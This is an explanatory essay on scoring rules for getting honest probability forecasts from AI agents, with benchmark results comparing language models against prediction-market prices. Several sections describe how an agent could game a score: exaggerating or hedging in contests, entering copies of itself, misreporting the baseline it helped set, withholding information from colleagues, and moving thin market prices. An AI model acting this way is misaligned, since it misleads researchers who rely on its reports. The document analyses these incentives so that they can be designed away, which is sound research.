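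Letting the agent divide its stake doesn't by itself stop the exaggeration. If the agent puts a share p on abolition and the rest on survival, it earns p/0.2 if abolition happens and (1 − p)/0.8 if it doesn't. Its expected earnings are linear in p, as under the linear score, so it still puts everything on abolition.

Taking the logarithm of the earnings fixes this. The agent now expects

q log₂(p/0.2) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − p)/0.8)

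which is its expected log score minus a term that its report can't affect. The best stake is therefore p = q. At a belief of 30%, the agent expects 0.3 × 0.585 − 0.7 × 0.193, or about 0.04 bits. That is a small reward for a belief that barely departs from the baseline, and it seems about right. If the agent stakes everything on abolition, it has a 70% chance of an infinite loss.

Gamblers call this Kelly betting, after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, and it suits anyone who reinvests their winnings. Suppose the agent makes 100 such bets, divides its capital 30 to 70 each time, and wins its bet on abolition 30 times. Its capital grows by a factor of about 17 (1.5³⁰ × 0.875⁷⁰). A gambler who stakes everything on abolition every time has higher expected winnings, but only about a six in a million chance of having any money left after ten bets. The logarithm makes the agent care about growth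 over many bets, so it has to account for the chance of being wrong.

Molchan (2016), in *A note on the ranking of earthquake forecasts*, shows how closely the two payments are related. Let r be the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred, divided by its baseline probability. The logarithmic payment is ln r, and the gambler's profit on a stake of 1 is r − 1. These are nearly equal when r is close to 1, so the choice hardly matters for timid forecasts. With a forecast of 80% against a baseline of 20%, r is 4 if the effect disappears and 0.25 if it survives. The profit is 3 or −0.75, while the logarithmic payment is 1.39 or −1.39. Without the logarithm, the reward for a bold success is therefore more than twice as large, and the penalty for a bold failure is about half as large.

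### Betting against other forecasters

Seismologists have used payments of this kind to rank earthquake forecasts. They wanted to avoid choosing a baseline, so Jiancang Zhuang and Jeremy Zechar developed the parimutuel gambling score, in which the forecasters themselves set the odds. The forecasts cover a grid of cells, each a small area over a fixed period. For every cell, each forecaster stakes one unit, a share p on at least one earthquake and the rest on none. Those who backed what happened divide the pool in proportion to their stakes. If p̄ is the average forecast, a forecaster's profit is

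- p/p̄ − 1 if there is an earthquake
- (1 − p)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if there isn't.

Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with more than two forecasters. If the true probability is p*, the expected profit is

(p − p̄)(p* − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

With two forecasters, this is positive for whichever one is closer to the truth. With three or more, compare a forecaster who reports p with one who reports the true p*. The first expects to earn more by

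(p − p*)(p* − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

If the average forecast is too low, the second factor is positive, and a forecast above the true probability p* earns more than forecasting p*, unless it is high enough to pull the average up to p*. Suppose the other forecasts average half of p*. In a field of three, any forecast between p* and twice p* earns more than forecasting p*. In a field of twenty, that range extends to 10.5 times p*. If the other forecasts are too high, understating the probability earns more instead. In the running example, an agent that believes 80% and faces two rivals at 20% expects a profit of 0.67 from an honest report and 0.71 from claiming certainty.

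An example from Molchan shows that more data doesn't fix the problem. In it, earthquakes are equally likely anywhere along a line. One forecaster says so, a second puts all the probability on the first 70% of the line, and a third puts it all on the last 25%. In the long run the second forecaster scores higher than the first, even though 30% of the earthquakes strike where the second said they couldn't. Molchan notes that taking logarithms, with the same average forecast as the baseline, gives the true forecast the highest score.

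Even with two forecasters, the guarantee covers only which one beats the other, not how much they profit. If the true probability is 0.001 and the rival reports 0.004, a forecaster who wants the largest profit should report zero. This matters when organisers rank several models by their profits against one reference model. Serafini and colleagues calculated the effect of such a ranking in their comparison of 10,000 predictions, where the correct probability is now 0.001, the competitor's forecast is a third of that, and the reference model's is five times the correct value. The gambling score would favour the competitor 33% of the time and the correct forecast less than 0.01% of the time. The Brier and log scores would usually favour neither, and would favour the wrong forecast only 0.05% of the time.

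The same bias appeared in a more realistic test that treated a published five-year forecast for Italy as the truth. When the pool also included a forecast five times too high, scaled-down copies of the true forecast had higher expected scores than the original. Over 99% of the cells have no earthquake, so a forecaster who gives low probabilities gains a little in almost every cell.

Because every forecast moves the odds, someone can change how two models rank against each other by entering a third. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a similar trick on platforms that score people relative to one another. A forecaster opens many accounts, submits bad forecasts from them, and looks better by comparison. Copies of an AI agent would do this more cheaply than people.

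### Contests in which only the top score wins

Researchers who run several agents and keep only the one with the best score are in effect holding a contest. Even under a strictly proper scoring rule, the report that gives an agent the best chance of winning can differ from its honest prediction. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises her chance of winning to 80% by her own estimate.

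In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen found that Metaculus tournaments, which paid only the top few places, gave forecasters the same reason to distort their probabilities. The prizes also discouraged them from sharing what they knew. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less for that reason.

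Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honest reporting is not always the best strategy in a forecasting contest, even a long one. Many forecasters had believed that it would win in a long enough contest because luck averages out. In the paper's counterexample, which uses the Brier score, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the others know nothing and report 50%. The informed forecaster does better by reporting a probability halfway between the truth and 50%, and no equilibrium is even approximately truthful, however many events there are.

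Suppose the informed agent knows that each ablation in a series has an 80% chance of going a particular way. If it reports 80% every time, it beats a rival who reports 50% whenever more than 65% of the ablations go that way. If it hedges by reporting 65%, it wins whenever more than 57.5% do. So by hedging, the agent wins every contest it would have won by reporting honestly, plus those in which more than 57.5% but at most 65% of the ablations go that way. Hedging lowers the agent's expected score, but the agent is so far ahead that a steadier score helps it more, just as running down the clock helps a basketball team with a big lead.

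The gain from hedging can be tiny, however. With 20 ablations and one rival, the honest agent wins 94% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and the hedging agent wins 99%. With 100 ablations, the honest agent wins more than 99.9% of the time. The theorem shows that long contests don't make honesty optimal, but an agent with any other reason to be honest would lose very little by being honest.

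Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive, because they need a lucky score. Monroe and colleagues show that when an informed forecaster competes against one uninformed rival on a single event, both claim certainty. If the informed forecaster knows that the event has an 80% probability, the rival picks yes or no at random and still wins 35% of the time.

But Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be roughly truthful if they are evenly matched and each is unsure enough about the other's reports. Each forecaster's chance of winning then rises almost linearly with their score, so maximizing the score nearly maximizes the chance of winning. They expect this to fail when there are several good forecasters, because each must beat the best of the rest and so needs luck again. This conjecture fits the Kaggle winner's behaviour, and the same situation arises when a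 laboratory chooses among many similar agents.

### Turning the contest into a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues show that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. There are infinitely many possible reports but only a few possible winners, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. Their repair is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. With n forecasters on one question, forecaster i wins with probability

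1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others)

where R is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (p − x)². Nothing the forecaster reports can change the others' scores, so the best way to raise its chance of winning is to maximize its own expected score, which requires honesty. An agent that believes 80% and faces a rival at 20% expects to win 68% of the time with an honest report and 66% if it claims certainty. As with lottery tickets for a single agent, its attitude to risk makes no difference.

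The subtraction is essential. A simpler design would divide each score by the sum of all the scores, so that the chances add up to 1. But that sum depends on the outcome and on the agent's own report. Against the same rival, the agent would win 63.6% of the time by reporting 80% and 64.3% by reporting 70%. (Group-relative training of language models, which often divides rewards by their spread within a group, raises a similar concern.)

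The best forecaster often loses a lottery that makes honesty optimal. With n forecasters and one question, the best forecaster's chance of winning can't exceed 2/n, which is 2% in a field of 100. For several questions, the lottery can average each forecaster's chances over all of them, which keeps honesty optimal but doesn't raise the limit. Alternatively, the organisers can hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 100%.

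This second design guarantees honesty only if the forecasters believe the questions' results are independent. Ablations that all test the same explanation would violate that condition, because the first failure lowers the odds that the rest will succeed. Both lotteries also give every entrant an equal starting chance, so an agent can improve its prospects by entering ten copies of itself, without knowing anything more.

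The lotteries need a score with a lower limit, which excludes the log score. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest can reliably give better odds to the forecaster with the better expected log score. Researchers who want to use the log score have to give up the single prize and pay each agent for its own forecasts.

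## Measuring information gain over a baseline

An agent that receives its own log score for each forecast still earns most on questions that everybody can answer. It expects −0.08 bits from predicting, at 99%, that removing the model's final layer will turn the output into gibberish, and −0.72 bits from its honest 80% on the ablation. Only the second forecast tells the researchers anything new. To correct for this, they can subtract the score that a baseline forecast gets on the same outcome. If the agent gave probability p to what happened and the baseline gave it probability b, the agent's information gain is

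log₂ p − log₂ b = log₂(p/b)

If the agent assigns an 80% probability to the ablation abolishing the effect and the baseline assigns 20%, the agent's gain is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits if the ablation abolishes the effect and log₂(0.2/0.8) = −2 bits if it doesn't. If 80% is what the agent actually believes, its expected gain is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

A gain of one bit means that the agent gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the baseline did. In *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, Wheatcroft (2019) favours reporting the average difference because anyone can convert it back into probabilities. The agent that sorted 100 ablations into 20 at 80% and 80 at 5% had an average gain of 0.22 bits over the 20% base rate, so it typically gave the actual results about 1.17 times the probability that the base rate did.

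For numerical predictions, the ratio of two probability densities replaces p/b. If the researchers switch from percentage points to fractions, both densities change by the same factor, so the gain stays the same. This also holds for smooth transformations that stretch some parts of the scale more than others, such as taking logarithms of a positive quantity. With some other proper scores, a smooth transformation can change which forecast scores better, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out.

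### The expected gain

If the agent's belief q is correct and it reports q, its expected gain is

q log₂(q/b) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − b))

This expected gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's belief from the baseline b. The same divergence appeared earlier as the expected loss from misreporting, with the report in place of the baseline. The expected gain can't be negative, because the agent could always report b and gain zero, and under a proper score the honest report does at least as well in expectation. It is zero only if the agent agrees with the baseline.

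The divergence also has a meaning in data compression. Suppose someone records the results of many experiments in a code that gives shorter codewords to more probable results. If they design the code for the baseline's probabilities but the results follow the agent's, the divergence is the average number of unnecessary bits per result.

Expected information gain changes when the forecast and the baseline are swapped, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. An agent that correctly predicts 50% against a baseline of 3% expects to gain 1.55 bits, while one that correctly predicts 3% against a baseline of 50% expects to gain 0.81 bits. The first agent expects more because it has a 50% chance of seeing an outcome that had only a 3% probability under the baseline.

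If the agent's belief is wrong, its honest report can score worse on average than the baseline. Suppose the effect disappears with frequency f in ablations where the agent gave that outcome an 80% probability. The agent's average gain is then 2f − 2(1 − f) = 4f − 2 bits, which is 0.4 at a frequency of 60% and −0.4 at 40%. At 40%, the effect disappears twice as often as the baseline predicted, so the agent was right to go above 20%, but its probability was so high that the researchers would have been better off with the baseline.

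An agent's average gain over a whole programme of experiments is also limited. If one in five ablations succeeds, an agent that always knew the result in advance would gain log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits on each success and log₂ 1.25 = 0.32 bits on each failure, for an average of 0.72 bits. A calibrated forecast of 80% gains 1.2 bits on average, but an agent can make that forecast for at most a quarter of the ablations, because 80% of a quarter is one fifth, which accounts for all the successes.

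### What subtracting a baseline changes

The agent's report affects log₂ p but not log₂ b, so the honest report still has the highest expected reward, as with the logarithmic payment at baseline odds. This holds even if the baseline is very inaccurate, as long as the agent can't influence it. The same argument applies to the Brier score, where the gain is (b − x)² − (p − x)².

Rewarding information gain changes how much an agent scores on each question, as the table shows for four predictions made with correct beliefs. It doesn't make the agent any bolder on a question it has to answer.

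| Prediction | Baseline | Belief | Expected log score | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the final layer produces gibberish | 99% | 99% | −0.08 | 0 |
| The ablation abolishes the effect | 20% | 80% | −0.72 | 1.20 |
| A second model improves after the same ablation | 50% | 60% | −0.97 | 0.03 |
| An unrelated component turns out to matter | 3% | 50% | −1.00 | 1.55 |

The plain log score ranks the obvious prediction first and the most informative one last, and information gain reverses that order. It also lets the researchers make rough comparisons between agents that answered different questions, because an agent no longer looks good merely for having received easy ones. These comparisons depend on the quality of the baselines. If one agent's questions come with a careful baseline and another's with a careless one, the second agent will look more informative than it is.

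### Skill scores that divide by the baseline

Meteorologists usually express improvement over a baseline as a proportion. If we count Brier errors as penalties, so that lower is better, the usual skill score is

1 − (agent's penalty) / (baseline's penalty)

A perfect forecast gets 1 and a forecast that matches the baseline gets 0. Dividing the difference between the forecast's score and the baseline's score to get this scale can make a proper scoring rule improper.

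Apply the formula to a single ablation. The baseline's 20% incurs a penalty of 0.64 if the effect disappears and 0.04 if it survives. The agent's own errors therefore count sixteen times as heavily when the effect survives. Setting the derivative of the expected skill score to zero gives

reported odds = believed odds × (b/(1 − b))²

The agent believes 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1/16 gives odds of 1 to 4, so its best report under the skill score is 20%, the same as the baseline. The agent has excellent evidence, but if it reported its true belief, it would expect a skill score of −2.25 instead of the zero it gets by repeating the baseline.

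In 1973, Murphy found that both the individual and the collective form of this score encourage hedging. The individual form can encourage a lot of it. The collective form, which divides total penalties over a whole set of forecasts, encourages only a little, and the effect fades as the set grows. Murphy considered the collective form approximately strictly proper for sets of 100 or more. In the running example, if the agent makes ten independent forecasts, believes 80% each time and receives one skill score for the set, its best report is about 78%. With a hundred forecasts, it is 79.8%.

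The exception is a skill score whose denominator researchers fix in advance. Forecasting a base rate of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If they divide by 0.16 whatever the outcome, the skill score is a rescaled Brier score and remains strictly proper. Fixing only the baseline forecast isn't enough, because its penalty still depends on the outcome. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, add that the base rate must not come from the data used to assess the forecasts. In practice, meteorologists often calculate it from the same data, which makes the score proper only in the limit of a large sample.

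Wheatcroft raises two further objections, which apply even if nobody is trying to game the score. The first is that ratios are biased in small samples. He compares the mean squared errors, over N predictions, of two equally accurate systems that predict a number with independent bell-curve errors. The average skill score of one relative to the other is −2/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for ten predictions, although the true difference is zero. The simple difference between their mean squared errors is not biased.

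His other objection is that a score of 1 would require knowing every outcome in advance, which is usually impossible. The forecaster who stated the correct frequencies of 70% and 7.5% for the hundred ablations gets a Brier skill score of just 0.39, but nobody could do better if the available evidence only sorts the ablations into those two groups.

### No common zero for ignorance

Meteorologists call a score equitable if every agent that knows nothing about the individual cases (here, ablations) gets the same average score. Any higher average would then show knowledge. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that an additive score, which sums or averages separate scores for each forecast, can't be both equitable and strictly proper.

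The proof compares two conditions on slopes. Let R₁(p) be the reward for reporting p if the event happens and R₀(p) the reward if it doesn't, and let π be the base rate. An agent that always reports p receives, on average, πR₁(p) + (1 − π)R₀(p). If this is the same for every p, its slope is zero everywhere, so

R₀′(p) / R₁′(p) = −π/(1 − π)

which is a fixed number. Propriety requires that an agent with belief q can't gain by moving away from p = q. The slope of qR₁(p) + (1 − q)R₀(p) must therefore be zero at p = q, for every possible q, which gives

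R₀′(p) / R₁′(p) = −p/(1 − p)

and this ratio changes with p. No pair of reward functions can satisfy both conditions. A less formal version is that an agent whose only knowledge is the base rate must do better by reporting it than by reporting anything else, so other constant reports have to earn less.

In the example, an agent that always reports 20% gains nothing over the base rate. An agent that always reports 50% loses 0.28 bits per ablation, and one that always reports 5% loses 0.20. None of them can tell one ablation from another. (The bookmaker's payment at baseline odds does treat them all alike, with an expected reward of 1, and accordingly it isn't strictly proper.)

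A proper score can therefore give zero to only one kind of uninformed forecast. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that a forecasting system can have negative skill relative to the base rate and positive skill relative to random probabilities. They suggest either requiring a system to beat the best possible uninformed forecast or dropping the word "skill" and comparing systems in pairs. They consider propriety the more important property, which seems right here, since an agent that says 50% when the laboratory's records show 20% has ignored useful information. The theorem doesn't cover scores whose denominators depend on the whole data set. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the conflict extends to those scores too, but they don't prove it.

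### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline determines what the information gain measures. Gain over a base rate shows whether the agent knows more than how often such experiments succeed. Gain over a simpler model shows whether the agent adds anything to that model's forecast. Market prices and other experts' forecasts are usually harder to beat, since they can include knowledge that nobody has written down. To measure what an explanation contributes, researchers can use the same model's forecast without the explanation as the baseline.

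Several baselines are easy to use together because information gains add up. Suppose a simple rule based on the component's activity gives abolition a 50% chance, and the agent's underlying model gives 65% when it has the data but not the explanation. The table breaks down the agent's gain.

| Forecast | Chance of abolition | Gain over row above if effect disappears | Gain if it survives | Expected gain at 80% |
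|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | – | – | – |
| Simple rule | 50% | +1.32 | −0.68 | 0.92 |
| Same model without explanation | 65% | +0.38 | −0.51 | 0.20 |
| Agent with explanation | 80% | +0.30 | −0.81 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to the original 1.2 bits. Most of that comes from the simple rule, and only 0.08 bits come from the explanation. Researchers who compared the agent only with the base rate would have credited the explanation with all 1.2 bits, fifteen times its contribution.

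Market prices and expert forecasts are harder baselines to beat, but they have practical drawbacks. Very few laboratories have a liquid market on the results of their own experiments, and asking colleagues for forecasts takes time that the agent was meant to save. A market price can also be too demanding a test of reasoning, because traders may know things the agent could not have found out. For routine work, a recent base rate and a simple model are probably enough, and expert forecasts can be collected for a sample of the questions.

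### How an agent can exploit the baseline

A weak baseline rewards forecasters for common knowledge. If the researchers use 50% as the baseline for every question, the forecast of gibberish after removing the final layer has an expected gain of 0.92 bits, compared with only 0.28 bits for the ablation forecast. Serafini and colleagues observe that seismologists often compare their forecasts with reference models they know are simplistic, such as one in which earthquakes occur independently at a constant rate. If all forecasters answer the same questions, a poor reference raises each one's total information gain by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. But it inflates the totals and invalidates comparisons between forecasters who answer different questions.

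Outdated baselines are harder to notice. Suppose the laboratory gets better at choosing components, so that 40% of its ablations now succeed. An agent that reports 40% every time gains 0.15 bits per ablation over the old baseline of 20%, or about 15 bits over a hundred ablations. That is two thirds of what the agent in the earlier example gained by sorting the ablations. The researchers can prevent this by recalculating the base rate before each batch, using only results that were available when the agent made its forecast. The automated discovery system AutoDiscovery has a related problem with an outdated prior.

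An agent that helps to set its own baseline can do much more damage. Suppose the researchers ask the agent what it expected before it examined the component, and use its answer as b. If it claims 5% instead of 20%, its expected gain rises from 1.2 to 2.75 bits with no change in its final forecast. Adding a log score for the initial answer would remove this advantage, since log₂ b + log₂(p/b) = log₂ p. But the total would then not depend on the initial answer, so the agent would have no incentive to give an honest one. To make the honest initial answer strictly best, the researchers have to give its score more weight than they later subtract.

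Including the agent's own forecast in a group average used as the baseline can reward the agent for misreporting its belief. Suppose the baseline is the average of the agent's forecast and a rival's 20%. If the agent reports its belief of 80%, the average is 50% and its expected gain is 0.28 bits. If it reports 60%, the average falls to 40% and its expected gain rises to 0.35 bits, the maximum. The agent therefore does best by moving towards its rival, unlike under the gambling score, which pushed forecasters away from the average. The researchers can solve the problem by leaving the agent's own forecast out of its baseline.

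The agent may also benefit from keeping other people ignorant. Suppose it has a private measurement that would move its colleagues' forecasts from 20% to 70%. It expects to gain 1.2 bits if it stays silent until they have given their forecasts, but only 0.04 bits if it shares the measurement first. A similar problem can arise without any intent to deceive. If the comparison model lacks a file that the agent could read, the agent's gain will include the value of that file. Researchers can remove the reason for secrecy by recording the baseline before the agent starts work, or they can reward the agent for disclosing what it knows. Under the economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, for example, forecasters update a shared forecast in turn, and each one earns the information gain over the previous forecast.

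Market prices can be manipulated in the same ways. An honest agent with a correct belief q expects a Brier gain of (q − b)² over a baseline price b. If it believes 80% and the price is 60%, it expects to gain 0.04. If it could push a thinly traded market down to 40% just before the organisers record the price, it would expect to gain 0.16. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of moving the price, so heavily traded questions are safer.

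### AI agents against market prices

Two recent benchmarks compare language models with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a platform where agents submit scrambled forecasts before a deadline and reveal them afterwards, so that nobody can copy anyone else's. The baseline is the market price at the deadline, and the "Alpha Score" is the market's Brier penalty minus the agent's. Five language models and an agent that picked probabilities at random each made about 350 predictions between January and April 2026.

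| Agent | Average gain over market price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.0049 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.0041 | 0.0037 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.0034 | 0.0035 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.0015 | 0.0017 |
| GLM-4.7 | −0.0077 | 0.0038 |
| Random | −0.1390 | 0.0192 |

None of the positive gains is statistically distinguishable from zero. Murphy's split suggests that the small gains had different sources. Claude Opus 4.5 separated likely from unlikely events better than the market (a resolution of 0.065 against 0.058) but was slightly worse calibrated. Gemini 3 Pro had almost the same resolution as the market and better calibration.

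According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, Grok and GLM mostly followed the market price and added noise. If the price is right, random departures from it lower the expected score by their average squared size, so a loss of 0.0077 corresponds to errors of about nine percentage points. An agent that copied the price would have scored zero.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, found a much clearer advantage for the market. They gave 12 models an archive of dated news and had them forecast 230 events from March to June 2026 as if the outcomes were still unknown. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a Brier penalty of 0.546, against the market's 0.498. (These figures aren't comparable with those from Foresight Arena, because they sum the squared errors over all possible outcomes and most of the questions had more than two.) A second measure, the agent's log score minus the market's,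 was negative for every model, with or without research tools.

The agents in Foresight Arena could look up the current price, while those in Forecast-Dojo never saw it. This probably explains much of the contrast, since an agent that sees the price can stay close to it and avoid a large loss. Ye and colleagues also caution that traders may have used information outside the news archive. From the first third of an event to the last, the market's penalty fell from 0.597 to 0.438, while the average penalty for models with research tools and no memory of earlier forecasts fell only from 0.670 to 0.606.

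Ye and colleagues removed events from the benchmark if the market already gave the eventual outcome a probability near 1, which should have helped the models. This excluded some of the market's best forecasts but kept the confident ones that were wrong, so the market's real lead may be larger.

### How many predictions separate skill from luck

Stephenson urged meteorologists to work out how a skill score varies when there is no skill, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a good score means anything. For the Brier gain over a baseline, the calculation is short. The gain on one question is

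(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p)

and only x is random. If the true probability is q, the variance is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this to calculate how many independent predictions are necessary for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, with a 5% risk of declaring one where none exists. For a true average gain of α, the number is

n = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / α²

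Detecting an average gain of 0.02 takes about 350 predictions if the odds are even and the agents' predictions differ from the price by 15 percentage points. Even odds make the outcomes as variable as possible.

However, the size of the gain depends on the size of the departure. An agent whose beliefs are correct gains (p − b)² on average, so a 15-point departure earns it 0.0225. If an agent gains only 0.005 on average, its departures are either smaller than 15 points or partly mistaken. The table compares the published assumption with the case of an agent whose departures are exactly right.

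| True average gain | Predictions needed, 15-point departures | Predictions needed, correct departures | Size of correct departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 310 | 14 points |
| 0.01 | 1,390 | 620 | 10 points |
| 0.005 | 5,570 | 1,240 | 7 points |

The platform's results suggest that 15 points was too high. Claude Opus 4.5's standard error of 0.0036 implies typical departures of about 7 points. If its true gain is the observed 0.0049, detecting it would take about 1,200 predictions, compared with 5,800 under the published formula.

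*Foresight Arena* needs some caution as a source. It is a preprint in which two employees of Devnull, a firm in Dubai, evaluate a platform they built. It describes the random agent as about 40 standard errors below zero, but its table gives 7.24. It also claims in one passage that bolder departures reduce the standard error, which contradicts its variance formula. However, the formula and the sample sizes derived from it are easy to check and are correct under the stated assumptions.

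It takes fewer bold predictions to show that an agent beats the market. Doubling a correct departure from the market price doubles the noise but quadruples the expected gain, so the agent needs only a quarter as many predictions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose scoring only the questions on which an agent clearly disagrees with the market. Under a ranking by average gain, an agent with a large advantage on one question and a small advantage on another can then raise its average by copying the market price where its advantage is small, because that question is no longer scored. Ranking by total gain avoids this problem.

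Information gain also provides a simple test of whether the baseline is wrong. A total gain of G bits means that the agent's forecasts made the observed results 2ᴳ times as probable as the baseline did. If the baseline is correct, the average value of this factor on one prediction is

b × (p/b) + (1 − b) × (1 − p)/(1 − b) = 1

and the average stays at 1 over a series of predictions, provided each baseline probability takes the earlier results into account. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can't reach 20 more than 5% of the time. A total gain of log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits is therefore reasonable evidence against the baseline. In the running example, three successful predictions in a row would give 6 bits, and so would four successes and one failure.

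This is far fewer than the hundreds above, partly because a move from 20% to 80% is far bolder than anything the market agents attempted. The test is also easier to pass, because it can show that the baseline is wrong without showing that the agent is closer to the truth. If the market price is even and an agent's probability is 15 points away and exactly right, the agent gains 0.066 bits per prediction, so it would need about 66 predictions, on average, to reach 4.3 bits. Showing that it is more accurate than the market would take about 250.

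Three successes also wouldn't prove that the agent's explanation is correct. Perhaps 20% is the right base rate for components in general, but very active components succeed 70% of the time, and the agent picked three of those. Comparing the agent's predictions with those of a rule that uses only activity would reveal this.

Both calculations also depend on how closely the outcomes are related. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that several markets on one election aren't independent. Ye and colleagues have 797 event-date combinations but only 230 events, and they calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole events. Ablations that all test the same explanation have the same problem. If the agent has found the right component, ten variations of the experiment may all succeed. If the baseline still gives the tenth a 20% chance after nine successes, the agent will get credit for ten discoveries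 instead of one.

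## Paying the agent to find out more before it predicts

A strictly proper score gives an ignorant agent no reason to hide its ignorance, but it may not give the agent enough reason to learn more. In the opening example, a ten-minute measurement of the component's activity has a 75% chance of raising the agent's belief from 80% to 95% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 35%.

Whether the agent takes the measurement depends on G, the convex curve of an honest agent's expected reward. If μ is its belief before the measurement and r its belief afterwards, it expects to gain

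average of G(r) − G(μ)

and it takes the measurement if this exceeds the cost. Under the Brier score the gain is the average squared movement of the belief, here 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675. An agent that would rather lose 0.1 points than spend the ten minutes will skip it.

Multiplying every payment by ten also multiplies the agent's expected gain from investigating by ten, so scoring rules can only be compared fairly on a fixed scale. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) require every payment to lie between 0 and 1 and look for the proper rule that makes this gain largest. If any proper rule on this scale can motivate the agent to investigate, that one can. Their model has a single, all-or-nothing investigation, and everyone knows the agent's starting belief. They had peer grading in mind, where a student who hasn't read a classmate's proof can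 always report the class average.

Adding 1 to the Brier score puts it on this scale and leaves the gain at 0.0675. For the log score, we first have to limit reports to between 1% and 99%, then shrink the payments to a range of 1. Its gain is then only 0.041.

### A bet at the prior

The best rule for a yes/no question has a V-shaped G, made of two straight lines that meet at the agent's prior belief μ. For a prior of 80%, one such rule pays as follows.

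| Report | Effect disappears | Effect survives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 0.25 | 0 |
| Below 80% | 0 | 1 |

This is a bet on whether the truth lies above or below the prior. It has the same form as the bookmaker's payment at baseline odds, with the agent's own prior as the baseline. An agent that skips the measurement expects 0.2 from either bet. If the measurement raises its belief to 95%, it bets on disappearance and expects 0.2375. If its belief falls to 35%, it bets on survival and expects 0.65. The average is 0.341, so the measurement is worth 0.141, about twice as much as under the Brier score. In general the gain is

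average of max(r − μ, 0) / max(μ, 1 − μ)

No other rule does better than a V. Any convex curve G can be replaced with a V by drawing straight lines from its value at μ to its values at 0% and 100%. A convex curve never rises above such lines, so the V pays at least as much as G at every belief the agent might reach, and exactly as much at μ, the belief it already has. The V also keeps payments within the permitted range, because its lines are no steeper at the ends than G.

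The V's advantage is largest for small discoveries. Suppose an agent starts at 50% and can learn something that will move it to 51% or 49%. The V-shaped rule rewards this with 0.01 and the Brier score with 0.0001. Li and colleagues prove that whenever the best rule gives a gain of *c*, the Brier score gives at least *c*², so this example is the worst case. They also prove that no rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32*c*². The limit on payments restricts how much the slope of G can rise between 0% and 100%. The V concentrates that rise at one point, while a rule that has to work for every prior must spread it over the whole scale.

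For a numerical result, the V-shaped rule gives the agent a bet whose payment changes in proportion to the result, which can be a poor way to reward knowledge. Suppose that after some ablation the model's accuracy will be 49% or 51%, with a 1% chance that it will be 0% or 100% instead, and that an investigation would reveal the exact figure. The agent starts with an expected accuracy of 50%, and the investigation usually moves it by one point, so the agent gains only about 0.015 on average. If the researchers instead ask whether accuracy will exceed 50%, the same investigation gains it 0.5. Li and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that asking only for an average can remove almost all of the incentive to investigate.

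### Scoring only what the agent knows best

Suppose the researchers plan ten ablations, and a day spent studying the model would help the agent predict all of them. The obvious reward is the average of the ten separate scores. With this reward, if the day's work settles only one or two of the questions, the agent's improvement on each of those counts for only a tenth.

Li and colleagues instead pay the agent for a single prediction, the one where its new belief earns the highest expected score under the V-shaped rule. The researchers can pick it from a full list of the agent's reports, or they can let the agent choose the question and give one probability. Both versions create the same incentives, but the second requires running only the ablation the agent chose.

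The difference can be very large. Take *n* questions that each start at 50%, and an investigation that independently reveals each answer with probability 1/*n*. On average it reveals one answer. A V-shaped score for a single question pays 0.5 more than ignorance if the agent knows the answer, so the average of *n* scores has an expected gain of 1/(2*n*). Scoring only the best-known question gives the full 0.5 whenever the investigation reveals anything at all, for an expected gain of

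½ × (1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ)

| Questions | Average of separate scores | Best-known question only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

The first column shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, while the second never falls below 0.316. Scoring one randomly chosen question would give the same weak incentive as averaging, because the agent would probably have learned nothing about that question.

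This method is optimal when the agent's possible beliefs are spread symmetrically around its priors, as they are here. Otherwise it achieves at least an eighth of the best possible gain. That is a weak guarantee, but it holds no matter how the questions are related.

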